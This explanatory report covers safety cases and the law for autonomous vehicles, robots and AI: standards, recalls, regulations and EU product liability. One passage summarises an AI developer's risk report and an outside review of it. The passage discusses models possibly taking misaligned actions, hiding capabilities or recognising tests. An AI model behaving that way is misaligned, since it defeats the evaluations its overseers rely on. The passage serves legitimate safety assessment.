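### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 sets out topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Intent and key principles*. Underwriters Laboratories, which published the standard, says it contains no pass-or-fail criteria for safety and does not cover road testing or acceptable levels of risk. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says that the standard gives an assessor criteria for judging a safety case but does not prescribe what the case should look like.

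Much of UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* consists of lists of prompts. According to its scope statement, these lists are incomplete and design teams are expected to add to them. The statement describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. The standard covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks on sensors but mostly excludes information security, though it does require a security plan.

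This freedom suits products as different as a mining truck and a small drone, but two companies can both follow the standard and accept very different risks. The taxi company itself chose to allow up to one stop in twenty to be in a traffic lane, and a buyer or regulator still has to judge whether that limit is reasonable.

UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the safety case after release. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that software updates, changes in the environment or unforeseen situations can invalidate a case. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report from a series of American workshops, similarly concludes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context.

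Developers make these checks with safety performance indicators, which are measurements attached to a claim or an assumption to test whether it still holds in service. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators from lagging ones. A leading indicator, such as the number of pedestrians that a single sensor fails to detect, can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. A lagging indicator, such as the number of collisions, records harm that has already happened. Ride smoothness is an ordinary performance measure rather than a safety indicator.

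For the taxis, one indicator would be the share of stops that end in a traffic lane. With 1,000 stops a month, a true rate of 5% would produce about 50 such stops, and the probability of 80 or more would be less than one in a thousand. If the company counts 80, the claim is therefore almost certainly false. Perhaps new cycle lanes have replaced the parking spaces in the survey. The company should then change the routes or the software, and it cannot rely on the claim until it has done so.

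An average like this gives no warning of a rare event that affects every car at once. The share of stops in a traffic lane could stay at 3% for years and then jump in one evening. The company would need a leading indicator for the shared cause, such as the number of times ten or more cars lose their connection in the same minute. The company would have to think of the network failure before choosing that measurement, so indicators work better at testing known assumptions than at finding hidden ones.

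### Learned components

Most of the taxi's evidence depends on engineers being able to list what each component might do wrong. Such a list is harder to make for a neural network that decides whether a parking space is free. The German project ExamAI examined whether existing machinery safety standards could deal with such components, and Adler and Klaes report that the standards fit them badly.

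IEC 61508 and similar standards prescribe development techniques for software but never state how much each technique must reduce failures. It is therefore unclear what a new list of techniques for machine learning would have to achieve to be as good as the existing list.

Learned models would not meet the failure probabilities that the standards set for hardware anyway. A safety function at SIL 4 may fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models in common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand. By those figures alone, such a model would qualify for SIL 1 or SIL 2. The comparison is rough, since many classification errors are harmless and a car's network classifies each object many times. But repeated views of a parked trailer are not independent, so the network may misclassify it every time.

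ExamAI proposed replacing the table of techniques with an argument for each product. The developer would first have to show that ordinary software could hardly do the job and that other parts of the system limit the consequences when the network is wrong. The developer would then argue that the network's failure probability is below a target and as low as reasonably practicable.

The best-known method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns the network is AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. For the network that looks for parking spaces, they would involve the following:

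1. Scoping: decide what the car needs from the network, such as recognising an occupied space from 40 m away.
2. Requirements: turn this into something measurable, such as a maximum share of occupied spaces that the network calls free.
3. Data: collect examples that cover the planned conditions, including motorcycles, low trailers and rain at night.
4. Learning: train the network and justify the choice of model.
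5. Verification: test it on data that the developers did not use for training.
6. Deployment: install it in the car and test it with the real cameras and computers.

Each stage ends with a GSN template that the developer fills in with the evidence from that stage. If verification shows that the network cannot recognise trailers, the developer may have to go back to the data or the requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and reports that the complete process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

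The hardest step is translating a need into a measurable requirement. In one example, Hawkins and colleagues turn the need to locate pedestrians near a crossing into a rule about the boxes that the network draws around people. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. A network that draws no boxes would satisfy this rule, so the developer also needs a limit on missed pedestrians.

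AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly networks that stop learning before release. It assumes that the requirements from the scoping stage are correct, so the safety case for the whole car has to show that they are. If nobody considered 1,000 cars looking for spaces at once, even a perfect AMLAS argument for the network would not reveal the problem.

### The Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

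On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The aircraft had a recent safety case, written by BAE Systems for the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, told the *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* that the work had produced a lot of paper and missed obvious risks.

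The inquiry's report, the *Nimrod Review* of 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). People working on the safety case believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They already knew what the conclusion would be, so the analysis became a box-ticking exercise.

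Nancy Leveson made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson would prefer that engineers try to show the system is unsafe. The engineers behind the taxi company's first argument, for example, collected 6,000 reassuring results about faults inside the car but never disconnected the fleet.

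MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe. It also says the Nimrod inquiry found that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident. The *Review* supports only part of this. It held that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, so it blamed the way people did the work more than the method. Critics can fairly answer that a method is weak if experienced organisations can apply it this badly and still approve the result.

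*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 reply to Leveson on a system safety mailing list, disputes that safety cases in particular cause confirmation bias. It reports that companies known to the writer presented the same arguments for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety case assessors, and that the writer saw no difference in how the two groups worked. This is one person's experience, but it is a fair reason to ask whether the alternatives are less prone to bias. The post points out that IEC 61508, a prescriptive standard, has weak requirements for accepting old software as "proven in use", and that this also encourages people to find what they hope to find.

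### Review, doubts and measured confidence

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that bias is a danger and propose ways to limit it, such as independent review. Habli and colleagues describe a British defence guideline that calls for more argument, more evidence and a more independent assessment as the problem and its solution become more novel. A driverless taxi would be near the top of that scale. Reviewers also need the skill to understand the system, and Adler and Klaes found that very few people know both safety engineering and machine learning well. Suppliers may also refuse to show reviewers the inside of their components.

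Reviewers may also disagree. Frameworks for auditing safety cases describe how to assess one, but Adler and Klaes found no objective criteria for accepting one.

Recording doubts addresses confirmation bias more directly. If the safety case must contain these doubts, called defeaters, and an answer to each, finding problems becomes part of the author's job. This brings the method closer to what Leveson wants. But a team can still write down only the doubts it knows how to answer, so it helps to give the task to people who gain nothing from the product's release.

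Some researchers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the conclusion. Suppose the reviewers are 95% confident in each of the taxi company's four claims. If their doubts about the claims are independent, they should be 0.95⁴, or about 81%, confident in the conclusion. If one hidden assumption lies behind all four doubts, the figure could be as high as 95%. But nobody has measured the 95%, and the reviewers would probably have given a similar figure before anyone mentioned the network. Adler and Klaes cite research that found "no plausible justification" for using such techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. Confidence figures may still help reviewers find the weakest branch of an argument.

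### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, reviewed the research and concluded that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. The main earlier study of their effectiveness, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill for NASA in 2017, relied on published work and interviews with practitioners. It identified seven claimed benefits, including better organised information and clearer assignment of responsibility. Reports on large projects such as the Channel Tunnel describe success but cannot show what would have happened with another method.

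Comparing safety cases directly with other methods would be hard because serious accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases secret, and no manager wants to pay for the same safety work twice. Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would compare a GSN safety case for aircraft software with a plain list of hazards and with the documents that the standard DO-178C requires. The study would count safety events caused by software over five years. They hypothesize that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but would reduce incidents in an aircraft that taxis by itself.

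The evidence for other safety methods is similarly weak, so weak evidence is not a good reason to return to checklists. But a regulator who demands a safety case is relying on plausible reasoning and experience. The time it takes also matters, because an engineer could spend a month polishing the diagram instead of disconnecting cars.

### Safety cases for AI models

Developers of general AI models have begun to write similar arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with what their developers intended, was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden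 capabilities. It also lists reasons for doubt, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The nearest equivalent to fault injection is Anthropic's experience with training processes it designed to be adversarial. From this experience, Anthropic concludes only that undiscovered severe, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument that depends on limited capabilities may fail with the next model, much as the taxi company's argument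 failed when all its cars stopped together. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. METR had wider access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

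### What the document can prove

A safety case also records what a company knew and when. Habli and colleagues list a practical way to establish due diligence as one of its benefits. If a taxi injures someone, the company can produce the fault-injection results, the survey and the reviewers' comments to show that it took care.

A safety case can also count against the company that wrote it. BAE Systems had left many of the Nimrod's hazards marked "Open" and "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many. An inquiry made these findings, not a court, but a lawyer for an injured person could read a safety case in the same way.

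Suppose the taxi company's reviewer raises the network failure in March, and the engineers calculate that the last car would wait 17 hours. The managers postpone the second network to save money. In June the network fails, and stranded taxis delay an ambulance. The March entry shows that the company foresaw the harm and decided not to pay for a remedy. If the managers had kept the fleet at 100 cars until the second network was ready, the same entry would support their defence.

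If a company leaves such doubts out of the safety case, a court may still order it to disclose emails and test logs that reveal them. The company would then have no record from the time explaining why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

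## Requirements that have the force of law

A company that writes a safety case voluntarily can choose what it contains and who sees it. Regulators can remove that choice by requiring a safety case before the first sale. They can also require a specific stop function and ban products that lack it.

Such a requirement can become binding in several ways. An EU regulation obliges the maker of the warehouse robot to fit an emergency stop, but specifies little beyond the aim of ending the danger quickly without creating new risks. The details come from a harmonised standard, a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A robot that follows the cited standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The maker may design the stop differently, but must then show compliance by other means. For a robotaxi, a requirement can also be a condition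 of a permit, and an authority can narrow or suspend that permit while the cars are on the road.

### UN Regulation No. 185

A UN forum adopted the text of UN Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026, the date of the press release cited in ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, because the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to participating countries on 30 July gives them six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had predicted entry into force in about a month. The regulation doesn't bind a country that objects, and a country that agrees can still postpone applying it.

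The regulation covers passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Under it, the authority also checks the manufacturer's organisation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the main duties, which begin with a safety management system covering development, production, deployment and monitoring on the road. Auditors examine this system, and in the taxi company example they might ask who had the power to delay the launch when a reviewer raised the network failure.

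The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. If the evidence comes from simulation, it must show that the simulation is credible. After approval, the manufacturer must report critical and significant occurrences, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

Pass-or-fail tests play a smaller part because they cover only staged situations. A track test can show that a car brakes for a dummy at 50 km/h, but little about how it will handle the thousands of situations it will meet in a city. The regulation also has to fit very different products, from a car that hands control back to its driver to a bus with no steering wheel. Siddartha Khastgir, an automated-driving specialist quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced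 at UN* (2026), welcomes this approach as technology neutral.

Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's judgement of a safety case can give a manufacturer access to many markets. At a drafting session in January 2026, the Swiss delegate asked whether authorities that only receive an approval must also meet the regulation's competence requirements, and the British delegate answered that only the authority granting it must. Relying on one authority's review saves effort, but a manufacturer may be tempted to apply where reviewers are least demanding. Guidance on interpreting the regulation should reduce the differences between authorities, although experts were still revising it in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

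In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would address outages like the one in Wuhan.

### Type approval in the EU

UN regulations enter EU law either as requirements for type approval or as alternatives to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025). The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, but they limit each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) is a step toward lifting that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

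The new rules for valet parking combine fixed tests with room for judgement. Testers place an object in the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The car has to stop, then continue once they remove the object. But the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that the car can detect. If the manufacturer chose a standing child, the basic test would not show how the car responds to a crawling toddler. The authority can request further scenarios, so whether this case is tested depends largely on its staff noticing the gap.

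### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. No authority approves a type of car before it goes on sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars afterwards, investigate problems and order a recall. Manufacturers must also recall vehicles that have a safety defect, even if the vehicles meet every standard. This duty matters for automated driving because no federal standard yet specifies how the software should drive. NHTSA was working on such requirements in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

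A bill before Congress, Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would ban the sale of an automated driving system unless its manufacturer had developed a safety case. The safety case would have to describe the system's redundancies, hazard analyses and criteria for acceptable performance, and explain how a Level 4 car safely reaches a minimal risk condition. Passengers in a driverless car would have to be able to command it to enter this condition and get out safely afterwards. The bill defines the condition as stable and stopped but doesn't say where the car should be, so Bryant Walker Smith's objection to the term would apply to federal law as well.

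NHTSA could ask to see the safety case but would not have to approve it. Manufacturers could certify their own safety cases, according to a legal analysis of an earlier draft, reported by Smart Cities Dive. The UN regulation, by contrast, requires someone outside the company to judge the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale.

*Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) reported in February that members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Its prospects then became less clear. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in June that the committee had passed a wider vehicle safety bill without major provisions on automated vehicles. A separate transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, contains rules for automated commercial vehicles that resemble parts of the SELF DRIVE Act.

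The most disputed part of the SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from banning the sale of a system that has a safety case. Supporters want one national rule instead of fifty state rules. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, expressed "grave concerns" about a broad and unnecessary extension of federal power. The objection is stronger because the safety case would not need prior approval, so a state could lose the power to ban a system that no federal official had examined. The bill would leave companies liable under the common law and reserve some powers to the states.

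### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo's experience in 2026 shows how recalls and permits work in practice. In April, six of its robotaxis in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the incidents to software that had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

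Waymo suspended freeway driving and filed a recall on 17 June. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% have the defect because they all run the same software. Waymo did not fill in the form's field for a violated federal standard, so the recall rested on the general duty to correct defects.

In the version that NHTSA received that day, Waymo promised details once a remedy was in place. It had begun to install new software the day before. The software helped cars recognize construction zones better and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, before every car had the update.

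The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. A day after three robotaxis drove into an active construction zone, another tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November.

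| Recall filed | What the cars did | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then moved off too early | Software already updated |
| May 2026 | Slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop | More restrictions in bad weather, new maps |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Freeway trips suspended, new software being installed |
| November 2026 | Entered and stayed in closed freeway lanes | Freeway trips suspended |
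| November 2026 | Responded wrongly to manual traffic control | Software already updated |

Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls covered. Rivers gives 4,488, which is Waymo's whole driverless fleet, including both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. That figure probably comes from the June filing, which gave the same number but covered only fifth-generation vehicles able to use freeways without a driver.

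The second November recall followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed a police officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The school bus recall also involved cars that had stopped correctly, but they set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Most of the violations that NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo had installed its remedy. The software can therefore have as much trouble determining when to end a stop as when to begin one.

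Several of these remedies began by restricting where or when the cars could drive. Such restrictions are quick to apply, but the company must then find a permanent solution. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flooding defect. In a letter, NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to amend its report because it had not yet described a final remedy.

The June recall let Waymo decide when its software was good enough for freeways, and Waymo turned out to have decided too early. The permit gave California a stronger tool, because the DMV could keep the cars off the freeway without first proving a defect. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so the state acted on the danger alone. An overall crash rate is a poor measure of the risk to workers in a closed lane, who rely on every driver to stay out of it. That weakens one objection Waymo could raise,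 that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall. Waymo could also object that a ban moves trips to streets with more pedestrians.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Robots in factories and warehouses come under Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. The maker usually assesses the machine itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. If a machine relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour for a safety function, an independent assessment body must examine that function as well.

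Many of the regulation's requirements turn the engineering measures described in the previous sections into legal duties. A fault in the hardware or logic of the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and a load that it holds must not fall. If a machine must stay powered during a stop, its control system must monitor that the machine stays still, as in a category 2 stop. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.

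The 2006 directive required a machine to stop automatically if it lost its radio link. The new regulation instead requires that a lost or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation. The warehouse robot will normally still have to stop, but a balancing robot may first have to lower itself to the floor.

New rules on the corruption of software and data cover both intruders and accidental changes. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The maker has to identify and protect the software and data that safety depends on, and the machine has to collect evidence of any intervention in that software. This evidence could help engineers recognise an attack sooner than the staff at the Saudi refinery did.

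Where a supervisory function is relevant to an autonomous mobile machine, it must let a person receive information from the machine remotely and warn them of danger. The supervisor may only stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position, and only when able to see the area directly or through cameras. The machine must not operate while this function is inactive. This rule is sensible in a warehouse, but it means that one failed server can stop every robot on the site. The maker must therefore check that a simultaneous stop is safe, for instance that robots will not block the fire exits.

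### Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies similar ideas to high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system and, where appropriate, interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe state matters when a system controls something physical. For example, ending an AI program that regulates the pressure in a city's water network could leave the valves in a dangerous position.

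Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, inside the system and in its surroundings. It mentions redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve this but does not require it, so a provider could argue that another method works equally well. The article also requires protection against attacks, including inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

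These duties do not cover all autonomous systems. Cars come under type approval, and the AI Act only requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. The agent paying suppliers in the previous example would probably fall outside both articles, because paying invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment has entered into force, according to ERTICO's news listing. Under the political agreement of May 2026, AI requirements for machinery are to come through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly from the AI Act. A surgical robot is a medical device, so its maker would still have to plan for the 2028 date.

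### Waiting for the standards

Delays in writing harmonised standards were a main reason for the postponement. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the AI Act in 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first public enquiry, on a draft quality management standard, began only in October 2025. A general standard on AI and functional safety, such as the planned ISO/IEC TS 22440, does not give a presumption of conformity unless a European version is adopted and cited.

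Machine builders are better placed because they already have hundreds of standards, including ISO 13850 on emergency stops. But a citation under the old directive does not automatically carry over to the new regulation, and some requirements are new. CENELEC has been working on EN 50742, a standard for protection against corruption. Where no cited standard exists, the Commission can write common specifications, and a maker who follows them gets the same presumption of conformity.

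### Vague duties and fixed rules

Manufacturers can fairly complain that phrases such as "unreasonable risk" don't make clear what is required. A small company may spend years on a product and learn only at the end that the authority expected a second braking system. Definitions can also cause problems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that when an expert proposed adding animals to the UN regulation's definition of other road users, some delegates asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question.

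Fixed rules are easier to follow but can quickly become outdated. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h, and governments raised the limit to 130 km/h two years later. A fixed rule can also be wrong from the start for a product its writers did not foresee. For example, the old requirement that a machine stop whenever it lost its radio link did not suit robots that have to balance.

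It seems better to set fixed rules where engineers already know what is safe and to rely elsewhere on safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a system is safe. A regulator can test whether an emergency stop overrides a start command, so that requirement should be a fixed rule. Where a car should stop after losing a sensor depends on the road and on what still works, so a safety case suits that question better. This division works only if the regulator has staff who can find the weak points in a safety case. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the UN rules as a beginning that will need continued refinement. Incident reports can show which general duties are ready to become fixed rules.

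### Paying to read the rules

The Machinery Regulation is free to read, but most of the standards that explain how to meet it must be bought. A small robot maker may need a dozen of them, and an injured worker may have to buy one to find out whether a stop button met it. In March 2024, in a case about four standards, mostly on toys, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. It held that the public interest in access outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. In 2023, an American appeals court ruled that a non-profit group could post standards that the law incorporates.

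Standards bodies reply that selling standards pays for writing them, and that free access would shift the cost to taxpayers or to the companies on the committees. Those companies might then have even more influence over the text. This is a serious problem, but it is a reason to find another source of money, because people cannot check whether a machine obeys a rule they cannot read.

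## Product liability in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A CE mark or a type approval allows a company to sell a machine, but a person injured by the machine can still sue the company under product liability law. In the EU and the United Kingdom, this is a form of strict liability. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A robot maker can therefore be liable for damage caused by a defect even if it tested the robot for years.

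Suppose a delivery robot is carrying groceries over a level crossing when it loses its mobile connection. The software stops the robot immediately. A train then hits it and throws it against a cyclist waiting at the barrier, breaking her leg and wrecking her bicycle.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) allows claims for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. The cyclist can therefore claim for her leg and her bicycle. The railway company cannot claim the cost of repairing the train under the directive, because only individuals can claim. Passengers who missed a flight because of the delay cannot claim under it either, because their loss is purely financial. They may still have claims under other national laws, such as contract or negligence law.

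### The change in December 2026

The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old rules covered only products marketed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the mistake in May. Robots already on the market by then stay under the old rules. Since the right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, courts may apply both sets of rules into the 2030s.

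Member states have to pass national laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since passed its law. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced the Bundestag's vote in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the new rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. Sweden is likely to miss the deadline, because the bill a parliamentary committee backed in November has a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*,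 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

### Software and the maker's control

Article 4 of the directive makes software a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a server, or is supplied as a subscription service. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company that develops a product for its own use does too, so a robotaxi company can be liable even if it never sells a car. The directive exempts open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a robot maker that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects.

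A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. The server that sends the delivery robot its routes would qualify, but the mobile network would not, because the robot's maker doesn't control it. However, the directive's preamble says a product could be defective if it relies on internet access and "fails to maintain safety in the event of a loss of connectivity". This closely matches the robot on the crossing, although a preamble only guides interpretation and the word "could" leaves the decision to the court.

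Under Article 11, makers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause is within their control. A maker keeps control for as long as it can send updates. If the robot crossed railways safely for a year and began stopping on the tracks after an update in 2028, the maker could not escape liability by proving that the robot had no defect in 2027.

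According to the preamble, the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. But a maker that could correct a dangerous fault and does not will have to pay for the harm. The maker is not liable for the lack of an update that the owner received but failed to install. If an update is so extensive that the law treats the result as a new product, the ten-year period starts again. Continued learning by an AI system can have the same effect.

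### How courts decide whether a product is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, whereas many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. It has to take all the circumstances into account, including:

- mandatory safety requirements, such as those on cybersecurity;
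- recalls and other safety measures by an authority or a company;
- the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold;
- the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it;
- any failure to prevent damage, if that is the product's whole purpose.

The last of these would apply to a run-time monitor or a light curtain that a company sells separately. According to the preamble's discussion of learning, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

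A recall counts as evidence but does not by itself create a presumption that the product was defective, because such a presumption might make companies hesitate to recall products. Similarly, a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better version or an update came later. If the maker releases new software that drives robots clear of the tracks, the cyclist can cite the update as evidence, but she needs other evidence too.

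The preamble also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this way in 2015 on pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. The reasoning applies particularly well to a fleet of robots, since every robot with the same software stops in the same way.

### Getting evidence from the maker

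Only the maker knows why the robot stopped. Article 9 lets the cyclist ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. Photographs, witness statements and a recording from the train's camera would probably be enough. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document.

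A court can require the maker to present evidence in an easily understandable form, and the preamble includes documents that the maker has to create by compiling its data. Reed Smith note that disclosure is a significant change in countries where parties have traditionally had little access to each other's files, and that communications with in-house lawyers are not confidential in many member states. The safety case and its reviewers' comments are obvious documents for a claimant to request. The maker can request evidence in return, such as a recording that shows where the cyclist was standing.

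Even with these documents, she may struggle to prove what happened inside the robot. Article 10 therefore contains several presumptions, all of which the maker may rebut.

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | 10(2)(a) |
| The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | 10(2)(b) |
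| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | A defect | 10(2)(c) |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage | 10(3) |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | 10(4) |

The preamble mentions that machine learning can make proof excessively difficult. The cyclist would have to argue that proof is excessively difficult in her case, but she would not have to prove this or explain how the AI works. She would then have to show only that a defect is likely. If her expert put the probability that the robot was defective at 60%, that would not meet the usual standard in a country whose courts demand near certainty, but it might be enough under Article 10(4).

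### The robot on the crossing

Assume that the maker sold the robot in March 2027, so that both the new directive and the EU Machinery Regulation apply.

If the robot met every applicable standard, the cyclist has no breach to rely on and must prove the defect herself. She could argue that the public is entitled to expect a delivery robot not to stop on railway tracks just because its connection has dropped. At 1.5 m/s, the robot needs little more than five seconds to clear an 8 m crossing. It could have done so using its own sensors, and it could also have checked the signal before it entered. She might also try to show an obvious malfunction, such as the preamble's example of an exploding glass bottle, but the maker would answer that the robot did what its designers intended.

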